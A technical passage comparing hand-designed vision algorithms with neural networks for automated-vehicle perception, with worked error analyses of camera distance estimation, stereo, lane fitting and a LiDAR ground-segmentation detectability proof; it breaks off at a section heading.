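# Hand-designed vision algorithms and neural networks in automated-vehicle perception: efficiency, flexibility and verifiability

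## What are the two ways of building a vehicle's perception?

Perception is the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the lanes, road users and obstacles around the vehicle. The data usually come from cameras, radar and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. The system's planner uses this description to choose a path and a speed.

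Engineers can write out each step of perception themselves, for example by specifying which brightness pattern counts as a lane marking, how wide the marking should be and which curve to draw through it. This produces a hand-designed function, which many sources call "classical". Alternatively, they can collect examples and train a neural network, a function with up to millions of numerical weights that a training procedure sets from those examples. Networks have largely replaced hand-designed functions for finding lanes, and *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) describes deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as the dominant approach. Hand-designed functions still have defenders because some are analysable, meaning that an engineer can derive their errors or limits from the design, the sensor and stated assumptions before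 the vehicle drives.

### What the planner needs

*Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) explains that a planner needs each lane line separately, as an ordered set of points or the equation of a curve, because it calculates the centre line from the lines on either side. An image with all the lane paint coloured in is therefore of little use to it.

Speed control can work with less information. In *EMS-Vision*, Hofmann, Rieder and Dickmanns describe a motorway cruise control whose controller received the distance and speed of one vehicle, the nearest in the relevant lane. It then kept a gap of, for example, 1.6 seconds, or 48 metres at 108 km/h. Most of the difficulty was in deciding which vehicle was relevant.

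One of the two ways perception can fail this controller is a missed detection, where it doesn't report an obstacle that is there and the planner carries on as if the road were free. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) looks at four fatal crashes under automated control for which public investigation reports exist. In three, the system did not detect, respectively, a truck, a white semi-trailer and a crash attenuator (the cushion in front of a barrier). In the fourth, the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her. Bansal and colleagues add that their summaries describe how the systems responded and do not necessarily give the cause of each crash.

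A false alarm is a report of an obstacle that is not there. Hofmann and colleagues name radar reflections from crash barriers as one source. They also describe a related error on bends, where the radar system can place a car from the next lane in the vehicle's own lane. Both errors make the controller slow the vehicle unnecessarily. Their system could brake at no more than 2.5 m/s², so these errors mostly reduced comfort, but a system with full braking power could cause a rear-end collision. Lowering a detection threshold to catch faint obstacles usually lets in more false alarms, so neither the false-alarm rate nor the rate of missed obstacles means much without the other.

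### A hand-designed lane detector, step by step

*Real time Detection of Lane Markers in Urban Streets* (Aly, 2014) describes a complete method for processing a single camera image of 640 × 480 pixels.

The first step is to correct for perspective, which makes parallel lane lines converge towards the horizon in a camera image. If the ground is flat and the engineer knows the camera's focal length, optical centre, height above the road and viewing angles, a matrix multiplication maps every road pixel to a point on the ground. Aly uses this step, called inverse perspective mapping, to produce a bird's-eye image of 160 × 120 pixels in which lane lines are upright, parallel and of constant width. On a slope or a rough road, the same step puts lines in the wrong place even when the detector found them correctly in the camera image, as He and colleagues point out.

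Next comes a filter for bright stripes. At each pixel the program multiplies the surrounding brightness values by a set of weights and adds up the products. Across the road the weights follow the formula

f(x) = (1/σ²) · (1 − x²/σ²) · exp(−x²/2σ²),

where x is the distance from the filter's centre and Aly sets σ from the expected width of a painted line, the equivalent of 3 inches. The weights are positive within σ of the centre, negative beyond it, and sum to zero. Even tarmac therefore gives a result of zero however bright it is, while a bright stripe that just fills the positive part gives the largest result. Along the road the filter smooths over a length that Aly sets to the equivalent of 1 metre. The program keeps the highest 2.5% of the results and deletes the rest.

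To find lines, the program then adds up the pixel values in each column of the picture and treats peaks in these sums as candidates. Around each candidate it runs RANSAC, a procedure that repeatedly fits a line through a few randomly chosen points, scores each fit and keeps the best. This limits the influence of stray bright pixels. A second RANSAC pass fits a curve with four control points. The curve's score is the sum of the pixel values along it, reduced if the curve is short or strongly bent. Finally, the program rejects any curve that is far from upright in the bird's-eye picture.

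*Deep Learning-Based Road Lane Quality Assessment from Egocentric Dashcam Video* (2026) describes the traditional method of lane detection as combining the Canny edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, with the Hough transform, in which edge pixels vote for the lines that could pass through them. Shadows, changing light, worn paint and occlusion make such methods less reliable.

Aly tested the method on 1,224 hand-labelled frames of city streets. It detected 96.34% of the boundaries of the vehicle's own lane, with a false-positive rate of 11.57%, at 50 images per second on an ordinary PC of the time. On one of the four clips the false-positive rate was 38.38%, mostly because the street had no painted line on the right and the program reported the curb instead. Aly considers this harmless because a curb also bounds the lane. These errors also show that the filter detects a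 brightness pattern of a certain width, whether or not paint produces it.

Aly processes each image separately, while Hofmann and colleagues add tracking over time. They describe the road by a few quantities, including its curvature, the lane width, and the vehicle's sideways offset and heading. Every 40 milliseconds, the program uses these quantities to predict where each marking should appear in the new image, and searches only there for a dark–bright–dark transition. A Kalman filter then corrects the quantities using the difference between the predicted and measured positions, taking into account the uncertainty of both. If another vehicle covers part of a search area, the program excludes that part. Every quantity has a physical unit, so an engineer can calculate how an error in the camera's pitch angle, for example, would shift the estimated lane.

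### A neural network for the same task

A convolutional neural network also slides small filters over the image, multiplying pixel values by weights and adding the results, as Aly's method does. But Aly calculated the weights from the width of a painted line, while the network's weights are set by training. The network also has many filters arranged in many layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before.

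For *Spatial As Deep*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2017) recorded more than 55 hours of driving in Beijing and extracted 133,235 frames, of which 88,880 were for training neural networks. People drew the lane markings on every frame by hand, even where a car hid the paint or the paint had worn away, because a human driver can infer such lines from the surroundings.

In training, the network produces an output for an image, and a formula called the loss measures how far this output is from the hand-drawn answer. Back-propagation then calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and the program adjusts all the weights slightly. Pan and colleagues ran 60,000 rounds of this with 12 images in each, about eight passes over the training set. They copied the starting weights for the first 13 layers from a network that others had trained on general photographs, instead of using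 random values.

The finished network takes an image of 800 × 288 pixels and returns a probability map for each of the four lane markings closest to the vehicle, along with a value indicating whether that marking exists. For each marking whose existence value exceeds 0.5, an ordinary rule-based program then takes the most probable position in every twentieth row and joins these positions with a smooth curve. Among other lane networks, some return key points, some return one position per image row, and some return the coefficients of a curve directly.

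Pan and colleagues contributed layers that pass information from row to row and from column to column, so that the visible part of a line can raise the probability of its hidden part. These layers raised the F1 score, a percentage that both missed detections and false alarms reduce, from 63.2 to 71.6 under their stricter matching rule. These figures are not comparable with Aly's, because the matching rules differ and difficult scenes such as night driving or crowded roads make up 72.3% of the Beijing data.

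When a lane marking is hidden, the image has no bright stripe to measure. The network estimates the marking's position from how lanes ran in its training images, which Aly's filter cannot do.

### Degrees of hand design

There is no sharp boundary between the two kinds. Methods at one end, such as Aly's detector, use geometry and rules, and a person chose every formula and threshold.

Many detectors combine hand-designed features with a trained classifier. The best-known example for pedestrians is *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*. Its hand-designed part calculates the direction and strength of the brightness change at each pixel, divides the image window into small cells, counts the directions within each cell and evens out the contrast over overlapping blocks of cells. A linear support vector machine then multiplies each count by a weight learned from labelled images,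 adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The method separated people from background almost perfectly on an older MIT database of pedestrian pictures.

Dellaert and Thorpe, in *Robust car tracking using Kalman filtering and Bayesian templates*, trained even less. To find the left edge of a car, their program took two numbers for each column of the image, its position and its average horizontal brightness change. It compared them with 20,000 labelled columns from 100 images to estimate the probability that the column was the left edge. A function of two numbers can be plotted on a single graph, so a person can inspect everything that training contributed.

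In a fully trained network, training sets both the features and the final decision, and there is no such sheet. Pan and colleagues still end with a hand-written rule applied to every twentieth row.

### Modular and end-to-end systems

How to build perception is a separate choice from how to connect it to the rest of the vehicle. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, lists the usual parts of a modular system as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Any of these may be hand-designed or trained, so a modular system can use a neural network for perception. Engineers can inspect what passes between the modules and trace a fault to one of them. But an error in one module can cause errors in later ones. In Kapse's example, a misclassified traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision.

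In an end-to-end system, a trained network maps sensor data to a driving path or commands, with few or no hand-designed steps between. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call the term "end-to-end" overloaded. Early systems went straight from camera image to steering angle, while many current ones still contain recognisable stages. UniAD, for instance, has stages for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, which its designers trained to support the final plan. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that such systems are displacing modular ones as the industry's main strategy, though this is a claim about the industry's direction rather than a count of vehicles on the road.

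### From Dickmanns's van to deep learning

Ernst Dickmanns and his group in Munich took an early lead with hand-designed vision. In 1987 their five-ton van VaMoRs drove itself at 96 km/h on an empty Autobahn, using processors of the Intel 8086 and 80286 generation. So little computing power was enough because the group used models of road and motion, according to a paper in *XVIIth ISPRS Congress (Part B5)*. In January 1989, *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) reported a network with 29 hidden units, trained on 1,200 simulated road images, that steered a van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Hand-designed systems stayed well ahead on real roads. The Munich group took part in demonstrations in public traffic near Paris in 1994, according to Dickmanns's *Vision for ground vehicles*, and drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark in 1995 with black-and-white, edge-based vision,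 according to its website, Dyna-Vision. Neural networks gained ground after 2012, when Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published a convolutional network for recognising objects in photographs. Deep learning came slowly to lane detection. In 2017, Pan and colleagues could name only one earlier attempt, from 2015.

### Known causes against learned correlations

Pomerleau made the case for neural networks in 1989. He wrote that the data, not the programmer, determine which image features matter to a network. After half an hour of training, his network followed roads about as well as a system his colleagues had spent many months programming and tuning. He called the fixed algorithms of Dickmanns and others "relatively inflexible" because they process images the same way whatever the conditions. He also recognized that a network will perform poorly if its training examples do not cover the conditions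 it meets.

Bansal and colleagues argue that before anyone relies on safety-critical software, someone must be able to show by logic what it will do. In a suitable hand-designed algorithm, people know and can write down the causes that lead from input to result. Supervised training instead captures correlations between images and labels, and a correlation that held for every truck in the training set is not guaranteed to hold for the next one.

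Their example is a detectability model, a formula that defines which obstacles a given algorithm and sensor will always detect, and at which distances. Suppose analysis shows that a LiDAR algorithm detects every obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy y ≥ ax + b, where a and b depend on the sensor. If road rules ensure that everything on the road is at least 10 cm tall, the algorithm will detect every obstacle within (0.10 − b)/a metres. The vehicle must be able to stop within that distance, which sets its maximum speed. Bansal and colleagues know of no comparable analysis for a perception system built on deep learning.

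The argument is stronger because the algorithm only has to detect that something is in the way, not identify it, for the vehicle to avoid a collision. Detection networks usually report existence and class together. The University of Illinois statement *Verifiable Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, from the same research group, warns that a mistake about the class can then cause an obstacle to go unreported. The pedestrian crash is consistent with this kind of failure.

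Aly's curb is a reason for caution about this argument. The rule "bright stripes of this width are lane boundaries" is also a correlation, although others can examine it because an engineer wrote it down. The argument is much stronger for detecting obstacles with LiDAR, because a solid body reflects the pulses whatever it is. Even then, the guarantee lasts only as long as the stated conditions hold on the road. The group's description of neural networks as "inherently unverifiable" is too strong, since researchers have verified some networks for small sets of inputs.

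The two approaches can be compared on efficiency, flexibility and verifiability, which are separate measures. Efficiency is the computing time, hardware and energy that a function needs for each image or scan in a given task. Flexibility is the range of roads, weather, light and objects over which a function keeps working, and the work needed to extend that range. Verifiability is the degree to which someone can establish, before the vehicle drives, that a function meets a stated requirement for every input within stated conditions. The strictest form of verification is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program or network meets a precise specification for every input in a stated set. A good score on a test set does not count as verification, because the test covers only the images in the set. Hand design does not guarantee verifiability either, since a hand-written program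 with hundreds of interacting thresholds may be as hard to analyse as a neural network. A small network can also run efficiently and remain unverified.

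## What can be calculated in advance about a hand-designed camera function?

A camera records the direction of each object in view, but not its distance. A small car nearby and a larger one further off can fill the same pixels, so a program that measures distance with one camera needs some other fact about the scene. In *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, Stein, Mano and Shashua (2003) used the camera's height above the road. Their program supplied adaptive cruise control (ACC) with the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead. They tested the system over thousands of miles of highway and also derived bounds on its accuracy from the geometry of the camera. An engineer can repeat this calculation on paper before buying a camera.

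### Distance from one camera

Assume that the road is flat and that the camera points parallel to it, at a height H. The horizon then appears level with the centre of the lens. A point on the road at distance Z lies H below that level. Its ray through the lens forms two similar triangles, one in front of the camera with sides H and Z, and one behind the lens with sides y and f. Here y is the number of pixels between the horizon and the image of the point, and f is the focal length, also in pixels. Therefore

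y/f = H/Z, which gives Z = fH/y.

The program applies the formula to the line where the back of the vehicle ahead meets the road.

Now suppose that the program places this line n pixels too low. It calculates fH/(y + n) instead of fH/y, so the distance comes out too short by nZ²/(fH + nZ). As long as n is small compared with y, this is close to

error ≈ nZ²/(fH).

Doubling the distance makes the error in metres four times as large and the percentage error twice as large.

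For a camera with f = 740 pixels and H = 1.2 metres, fH = 888. The base of a car 45 metres away appears 19.7 pixels below the horizon, and a one-pixel error changes the calculated distance by about 2.3 metres, or 5%. At 90 metres, the base is only 9.9 pixels below the horizon, and the same error changes the distance by about 9.1 metres, or 10%. *Monocular Vision Methods for Vehicle Distance Estimation* (Adrian, 2025), a summary on a circuit-board supplier's website, gives the 2003 paper's accuracy figures as about 5% at 44 metres and 10% at 90 metres, which agree with these results.

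The formula can also be used to choose a camera. If a customer wants a one-pixel mistake to cause a distance error of no more than 5% at 90 metres, fH must be at least 1,800, so a camera at the same height needs a focal length of at least 1,500 pixels. With an image 640 pixels wide, this focal length narrows the field of view from about 47° to about 24°, so a car cutting in from the side will enter the view later. A sensor with twice as many pixels across would keep the wider view but require more processing.

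The formula doesn't supply n, so someone has to measure it. For their thesis *Tool development and quantitative analysis for naturalistic Left Turn Across Path/Opposite direction*, which builds on the 2003 paper, Meng and Wang (2016) marked vehicles in video by hand. They measured the width of a car about 35 metres away ten times in the same image and got results from 23.4 to 25.6 pixels. The largest deviation from the average was 1.2 pixels, which corresponds to 1.64 metres of distance. A program may be more or less accurate than a person marking by hand, depending on how sharply the edge of the vehicle stands out.

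### Relative speed

Subtracting two distances and dividing by the time between them gives a poor estimate of closing speed, because both distances contain errors of a few metres and the time is a fraction of a second. At 45 metres, two one-pixel errors in opposite directions, half a second apart, would produce a false closing speed of about 9 m/s.

Meng and Wang use the growth of the vehicle's image instead. A vehicle of width W appears w = fW/Z pixels wide. If the width grows from w to w′ during a time Δt, the closing speed is

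v = (Z/Δt) · (w′ − w)/w′.

If the measured growth is off by δ pixels, the calculated closing speed is off by about Z²δ/(fWΔt). Like the distance error, this error rises with the square of the distance. It does not depend on the closing speed itself, and a longer Δt reduces it.

When a car 1.8 metres wide is 45 metres ahead of the same camera and a program measures the growth of its image to a tenth of a pixel, the speed error can reach 3.8 m/s between two images 40 milliseconds apart. Over half a second, it falls to 0.3 m/s. Errors are much larger for hand-marked images. Meng and Wang calculate an error of 10.55 m/s, which they call unacceptable, for a misjudgement of 2.2 pixels over a quarter of a second at 35 metres.

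A longer Δt has a price of its own, because the result is the average speed over the interval and the controller wants the speed now. If the relative acceleration is a, the average lags behind by ½aΔt. One error shrinks as Δt grows and the other increases, so there is a best interval. Leaving out a very small term in Meng and Wang's result, it is

Δt = Z · √(2δ/(fWa)).

For the car at 45 metres, with a relative acceleration of 2 m/s², the best interval is about 0.4 seconds and the two errors add up to at most 0.8 m/s. At 90 metres both figures double. When the relative acceleration is zero, the formula gives an infinite interval, so Meng and Wang suggest a practical limit of 2 seconds.

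An error in the distance Z also causes an error in the closing speed v, because Z appears in the formula for v. If the estimated distance is 10% too large, so is the estimated closing speed. At a true closing speed of 20 m/s this is a serious error of 2 m/s, but it nearly disappears when both vehicles drive at almost the same speed.

This accuracy suits cruise control well. At the 48-metre gap that the controller of Hofmann and colleagues kept at 108 km/h, a one-pixel error puts the distance off by 2.6 metres, less than a tenth of a second of driving, which a driver would hardly notice. The speed error matters more, because the controller must quickly detect that the car ahead has begun to brake. A car braking at 2 m/s² builds up a closing speed of 0.8 m/s in 0.4 seconds, so a speed error of 0.8 m/s delays the response by roughly 0.4 seconds. That delay is tolerable for gentle adjustments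 on a motorway, but much less so in emergency braking.

### When the camera tilts

All of these results assume that the program has the correct position for the horizon in the image. But the camera is fixed to the vehicle and tilts with it on bumps and under braking. With f = 740 pixels, a tilt of 1° moves the horizon by 740 · tan 1°, or about 13 pixels.

The base of the car at 45 metres should be 19.7 pixels below the horizon. If the nose of the vehicle dips by 1°, the whole scene moves up in the image, and a program that still uses the old horizon measures only 6.8 pixels and places the car at 130 metres. If the nose rises by 1°, the program measures 32.7 pixels and places the car at 27 metres. Overestimating the distance is the dangerous error, and hard braking causes it by pushing the nose down when the distance matters most. With the same 1° dip, the base of any car more than about 69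 metres away would appear above the old horizon, where the formula gives no usable distance.

Meng and Wang found the same sensitivity in their recordings, made with a camera of shorter focal length (about 523 pixels). A pitch error of 0.4° changed the estimated distance by 8 metres at about 35 metres, and by less than 2 metres at 20 metres. For their camera, Z = fH/y predicts a change of 6 to 9 metres at 35 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt.

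A road that is not flat has a similar effect. If the car at 45 metres stands on a rise of 30 centimetres, its base appears 14.8 pixels below the horizon instead of 19.7, and the program places it at 60 metres.

In *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images*, a patent application from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, Stein, Ferencz and Avni (2007) name three main sources of error in the 2003 method: the position of the vehicle's bottom edge, the position of the horizon, and roads that are not flat. They argue that averaging the distance over time would not help, because the distance itself changes from one image to the next, while the vehicle's width stays the same. Their program therefore estimates the width from each image as W = wH/y, smooths these estimates with a Kalman filter, and calculates the distance as Z = fW/w.

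The last formula does not use the position of the horizon. Tilting the camera moves the car up or down in the image but barely changes its width there, and in Meng and Wang's version of the formula a 1° tilt changes the calculated distance by only a few centimetres. A bump spoils a few of the width estimates, but the others outweigh them in the filter.

Smoothing removes random errors but not constant ones. If the camera points 0.2° too low, every width estimate at 45 metres is about 15% too large, and so is their average. The patent application addresses this by making separate estimates of the horizon from the point where the lane lines meet, from the movement of points on the road combined with the vehicle's speed, and from measurements of the tilt. Each estimate is weighted by a confidence value, which is lowered when the horizon jumps sharply, since that suggests a bumpy road.

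A designer could also look up the width instead of estimating it, but width varies by model. Meng and Wang's thesis lists widths from 1.66 metres for a Smart to 2.01 metres for a Volvo XC90. Assuming 1.9 metres for a vehicle that is 2 metres wide makes the calculated distance 5% too short, however sharp the image is.

### Two cameras

Stereo vision uses a second camera instead of an assumption about the road. The two cameras point in the same direction and sit a distance b apart, called the baseline. An object's image shifts sideways between them by d pixels, called the disparity. Similar triangles give Z = fb/d, which is the single-camera formula with the baseline in place of the camera height. A one-pixel error in the disparity therefore causes a distance error of about Z²/(fb).

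Khan and Morris, in *Safety of Stereo Driver Assistance Systems*, give a typical focal length of 5 mm, pixel width of 4.7 µm and baseline of 75 cm. These values make f about 1,064 pixels and fb about 798, slightly less than the 888 in the single-camera example. If both systems measure to the nearest whole pixel, this stereo system is therefore no more precise than one camera on a perfectly flat road.

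| Method | What it takes for granted | One-pixel error at 45 m | One-pixel error at 90 m | Car at 45 m after a 1° tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base of the vehicle (f = 740, H = 1.2 m) | Flat road, known horizon | 2.3 m | 9.1 m | Placed at 27 m or 130 m |
| Width of the vehicle (f = 740, W = 1.8 m) | Known width | 1.5 m | 6.1 m | Almost no change |
| Stereo (f = 1,064, b = 0.75 m) | Exact alignment of the cameras | 2.5 m | 10.2 m | Almost no change |

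Stereo needs neither a flat road nor a known vehicle, but it is sensitive to the alignment of the two cameras. If one camera turns sideways by 0.1° relative to the other, the disparity changes by almost 2 pixels, and a car at 45 metres appears to be at about 41 or 50 metres, depending on the direction of the turn. Blostein and Huang (1987), in *Stereo Determination of 3-D Point Positions*, calculated the position error caused by the pixel grid alone. They describe their results as lower bounds because the calculation leaves out lens distortion and other optical faults.

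Khan and Morris trace how the error affects the decision to brake. A distant object can approach for several images while its disparity stays at the same whole number, and during that time the system can only determine a range for its speed. In one example, the disparity changes after nine identical observations. The new value alone would allow a closing speed of up to 71 m/s, but the earlier observations rule out anything above 21 m/s. Because the speed is known only as a range, a system that warns whenever a collision is still possible will warn too often. For each position in front of the vehicle, their tool calculates the highest speed an object can have while still leaving the vehicle time to brake. It also shows how a different lens or baseline would change this limit. The tool's inputs include 1.5 milliseconds for detecting and classifying the object, but not the probability that detection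 succeeds.

### Time to contact

A collision warning does not always need the distance. Dagan, Mano and colleagues (2004), in *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, calculate the time to contact directly from the size and position of the vehicle in the image, without reconstructing the scene in three dimensions. If the image of a vehicle grows from w to w′ pixels during Δt and the closing speed stays constant, the time left after the second image is

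T = Δt · w/(w′ − w).

This follows from dividing the distance by the closing speed. The focal length, the camera height and the vehicle width all cancel, and the horizon does not appear, so the program doesn't need any of them.

Suppose the 1.8-metre-wide car is 45 metres away and the gap closes at 15 m/s. Its image is 29.6 pixels wide at first and 35.5 pixels wide half a second later, which gives 2.5 seconds to contact. An error of a tenth of a pixel in the measured growth changes the result by about 0.04 seconds, and an error of a whole pixel changes it to 2.1 or 3.0 seconds. When the gap closes slowly, the image grows much less and the percentage error is larger, but there is also more time to measure again.

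The formula assumes constant speed, so if the vehicle ahead brakes during those 2.5 seconds, contact comes earlier than the formula indicates. The time to contact also can't replace the distance in cruise control. A car that follows 5 metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to contact, although it is much too close. According to the Mobileye patent application, a collision warning can work from the change in image size, while cruise control requires the actual distance. Dagan and colleagues drove their system on highways and tested collision avoidance on test tracks.

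### Following pixel noise to a lane line

These calculations belong to a wider tradition called performance characterisation. Haralick complained in *Performance Characterization in Computer Vision* that researchers published vision algorithms to show that a task was possible, but seldom established how well the algorithms performed. An engineer who combines several such algorithms therefore cannot predict how well the whole system will work, and must find out by expensive trial and error.

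His remedy has three parts. The engineer describes the ideal input, for which the algorithm should give a perfect answer. The engineer then models how real inputs differ from the ideal, for example by random noise on every measured position, and defines a measure of the difference between the ideal and actual outputs. The error in one step's output can then be used as the input error of the next.

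Haralick's *Propagating Covariance In Computer Vision* gives a general method for calculating how input errors affect the output when the errors are small. Each step multiplies the error it receives by its sensitivity, which is how much its output changes for a small change in its input. When there are several quantities, the covariance matrix Σ records the size of their errors and how those errors are related. If the matrix J contains the sensitivities, the covariance matrix of the output errors is JΣJᵀ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The distance error nZ²/(fH) is the simplest case, with one input and one output.

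A lane line shows how it works over two steps. After the correction for perspective that Aly's detector also uses, a program has a number of points on the ground and fits a straight line x = p + qz through them, where x is the sideways position and z the distance ahead. In the first step, an error of one pixel sideways in the image becomes an error of z/f on the ground, or about 4 centimetres at 30 metres with f = 740. Assume, a little cautiously, that all the points have independent sideways errors with a standard deviation σ of 5 centimetres. In the second step, the fit combines the N points, and the standard deviation of the fitted line at a distance z is

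σ · √(1/N + (z − m)²/S),

where m is the average distance of the points and S is the sum of their squared distances from m.

With 11 points, one every 2 metres from 10 to 30 metres, the average m is 20 metres and S is 440. The standard deviation of the fitted line is 1.5 centimetres at 20 metres, 2.8 centimetres at 30 metres, and almost 10 centimetres if the planner extends the line to 60 metres. An engineer can therefore calculate, before any driving, how far ahead the planner may rely on the line, and can see that points further away would help more than extra points in the middle.

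The result depends on conditions listed in *Principles of covariance propagation*, a 1999 version of the same method. Among other things, the step must minimise a function that is zero for ideal data, and the errors must be small. A least-squares line meets the first condition, but whether the errors are small depends on the road. For the 1° tilt, the small-error formula predicts that the car at 45 metres will appear at about 16 or 75 metres, but the exact formula gives 27 or 130. The approximation is poor here because 13 pixels is not small compared with 19.7.

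Haralick also separates small errors that affect all the data from large errors that affect only a few items, such as a point that belongs to a different object. Algorithms that handle the first kind almost perfectly often fail on the second. In the lane example, if the last of the 11 points lies on the edge of a shadow, 1 metre to the side of the paint, the fitted line moves by 32 centimetres at 30 metres and by 1 metre at 60 metres. The shift at 60 metres is ten times the calculated standard deviation. Aly's RANSAC step can leave such a point out, but how often shadows produce such points depends on streets and weather and can't be calculated from the formula for the fit.

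### Finding the vehicle in the first place

The same difficulty is much larger for vehicles. Z = fH/y uses the position of a vehicle's base in the image, so something must first find the vehicle. *Real time vehicle distance estimation using single view geometry* (Ali, 2020) describes an earlier geometric method that measures from the horizon to the bottom of a "detected bounding box", the rectangle that a separate detector draws around the vehicle. In the single-camera cruise control described in *Perception advances in outdoor vehicle detection for automatic cruise control* (Álvarez, Sotelo and colleagues, 2009), a trained support vector machine detects the vehicles. In both cases, an error bound for the geometry is valid only for vehicles that the trained part has found.

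An engineer can read and change every rule in the hand-designed program that the Mobileye patent application describes, but the rules don't give a formula for how often the program will find the bottom edge of a vehicle. That depends on the shadows, paint and lighting it will meet. By day the program looks for a change from light road to dark shadow, and at night for the strip of road lit by the other vehicle's lights. It adds points for lines that end at the wheels, favours positions close to the expected one, and accepts the highest score if it exceeds a threshold. If more than half of the image columns in the search area contain confusing edges, it discards the image. According to the application, the inventors also tuned some of the width filter's settings on recorded data.

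Researchers have calculated error rates for the small building blocks of these functions. In *Random Perturbation Models and Performance Characterization in Computer Vision*, Ramesh and Haralick (1992) linked models of image noise to the probability that a program misses a feature such as an edge, reports one that is not there, or groups features wrongly. They proposed using these probabilities to choose thresholds automatically, and in a 1997 paper they applied the approach to a sequence of steps that extracts boundaries.

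In a simplified example, a program reports an edge wherever the measured difference in brightness exceeds 5 grey levels, and noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 levels. If the true difference is 10 levels, the program misses 0.6% of edges and reports a false one at 0.6% of the places without an edge. If fog reduces the true difference to 4 levels, the program misses 69% of edges. Lowering the threshold to 3 levels reduces misses in fog to 31% but raises false reports to 6.7%.

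All of these percentages follow from the noise and the threshold. To turn them into a rate of missed vehicles, an engineer would need to know how often a real vehicle differs from its background by 10 grey levels and how often by 4, which can't be determined from the camera's design. A vehicle also has many edges, and the errors in detecting them are linked because the same fog weakens all the edges.

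The detection rate has to be measured in tests. *A Methodology for Quantitative Performance Evaluation of Detection Algorithms* (Kanungo, Jaisimha and colleagues, 1995) describes the common procedure, in which researchers generate many images under varying conditions, run the algorithm on them, and plot missed detections against false alarms for each setting. The paper contributes a way to combine the resulting curves. Haralick also asks that the test images cover the whole permitted range of sizes, positions and lighting, and that the number of images be determined by the risk of approving an algorithm that should have failed.

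To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one vehicle in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 vehicles, sampled independently under the conditions in which the system will drive, and the detector must find every one. Showing a miss rate below one in a million takes about 3 million. Consecutive images of the same car don't count as independent, and a change in the range of conditions requires a new sample. The distance bound, by contrast, needs only a new value for f or H when the camera changes. The difference matters for cruise control because a missed car can make the controller accelerate towards it, whereas a 5% distance error shifts the gap by a couple of metres.

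## Can a hand-designed detector be proved to find every obstacle?

How often a camera function misses a vehicle depends on how clearly the vehicle stands out from the road, and nobody can calculate that in advance. LiDAR avoids part of this problem because it sends out its own light in fixed directions. Whether a pulse hits a box on the road can be calculated with geometry from the height of the sensor, the angle of the beam, and the size and distance of the box. Tilting the sensor by 1°, which ruined the single-camera distance estimate at 45 metres, changes the horizontal distance measured by LiDAR by only a few centimetres.

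*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used this geometry to prove which obstacles the Depth Clustering algorithm will detect. Igor Bogoslavskyi and Cyrill Stachniss designed the algorithm to group LiDAR points into separate objects. It first separates ground points from obstacle points, and the proof is about this step. The result is a detectability model of the form y ≥ ax + b.

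### What counts as finding an obstacle

An ordinary detector reports what an object is, where it is and how large it is in three dimensions. Bansal and colleagues argue that, to avoid hitting an obstacle, a vehicle needs to know only the distance to its nearest point, with a limited error, and the line across the road that it blocks. They find this line by drawing a circle around the sensor that just touches the obstacle, then taking the part of the tangent at that point that the obstacle covers. The obstacle's height matters only for deciding whether the vehicle can pass underneath, as it can with an overhead sign.

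Overestimating the distance is the dangerous error, so in their tests Bansal and colleagues accept any underestimate but limit overestimates to 10 centimetres plus 5% of the distance, which is 1.6 metres for an obstacle 30 metres away. The detection must also cover at least 75% of the blocked line. An obstacle completely hidden behind another doesn't have to be detected, because a vehicle that avoids the one in front also avoids the one behind it.

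Their argument for leaving out the object's class is mathematical. For each area that an obstacle occupies, they define a function that is 1 when the vehicle is outside the area and 0 when it is inside. A trip succeeds if the vehicle reaches its destination and the product of these functions is 1 at every step. The product is 1 exactly when the vehicle is outside the combined area of all the obstacles. The controller therefore needs only a map of that combined area, not where one obstacle ends and the next begins, or what any of them is.

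This is correct as long as the controller knows the occupied area at every step. It has to predict that area for moving obstacles, and the class helps because a pedestrian who blocks the same line as a concrete post now may have moved two seconds later. Bansal and colleagues assume the worst case instead. They use an obstacle's position, speed and maximum acceleration to calculate the whole region it could reach before the vehicle has stopped, and they count a collision risk if the vehicle's path enters that region. If the speed is unknown, they assume a high one. Leaving out the class therefore causes unnecessary braking but doesn't reduce safety, provided that the assumed limits are high enough. They also accept that a vehicle needs the class to plan manoeuvres and predict what others will do.

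### How the algorithm separates ground from obstacles

The main example uses the roof LiDAR from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of labelled recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo. The sensor's 64 lasers sit 2.184 metres above the ground and point at angles from 17.6° below the horizontal to 2.4° above it. As the sensor rotates, it records a new column of 64 distances every 0.136°.

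Depth Clustering works through each column from the bottom up and assumes that the first point is on the ground. For every further point, it calculates how steeply the line from the previous point rises:

α = arctan(Δz/Δx),

where Δz is the difference in height between the two points and Δx the difference in horizontal distance. On a flat road α is 0°, and on a vertical surface it is 90°. When α changes by more than a threshold from one point to the next, the program classifies the new point as part of an obstacle, along with all the points above it in the column. Bansal and colleagues set the threshold to 10°.

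Suppose the beams are 0.3° apart, close to the average for this sensor. The beam at 4.2° below the horizontal hits a flat road at 29.7 metres. A box 20 centimetres tall stands at 30 metres, and the next beam, at 3.9°, hits it 14 centimetres above the road. The line between these two points rises 14 centimetres over 26 centimetres horizontally, an angle of 28°, so the program detects the box.

If the box is half a metre further away, the same beam hits it 10 centimetres above the road, but 76 centimetres beyond the last ground point. The angle is only 8°, so the program classifies the point as ground. The beam above passes over the box at a height of 27 centimetres, so the program misses the box. At this distance, a box has to be at least 27 centimetres tall for the program to find it.

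### The theorem

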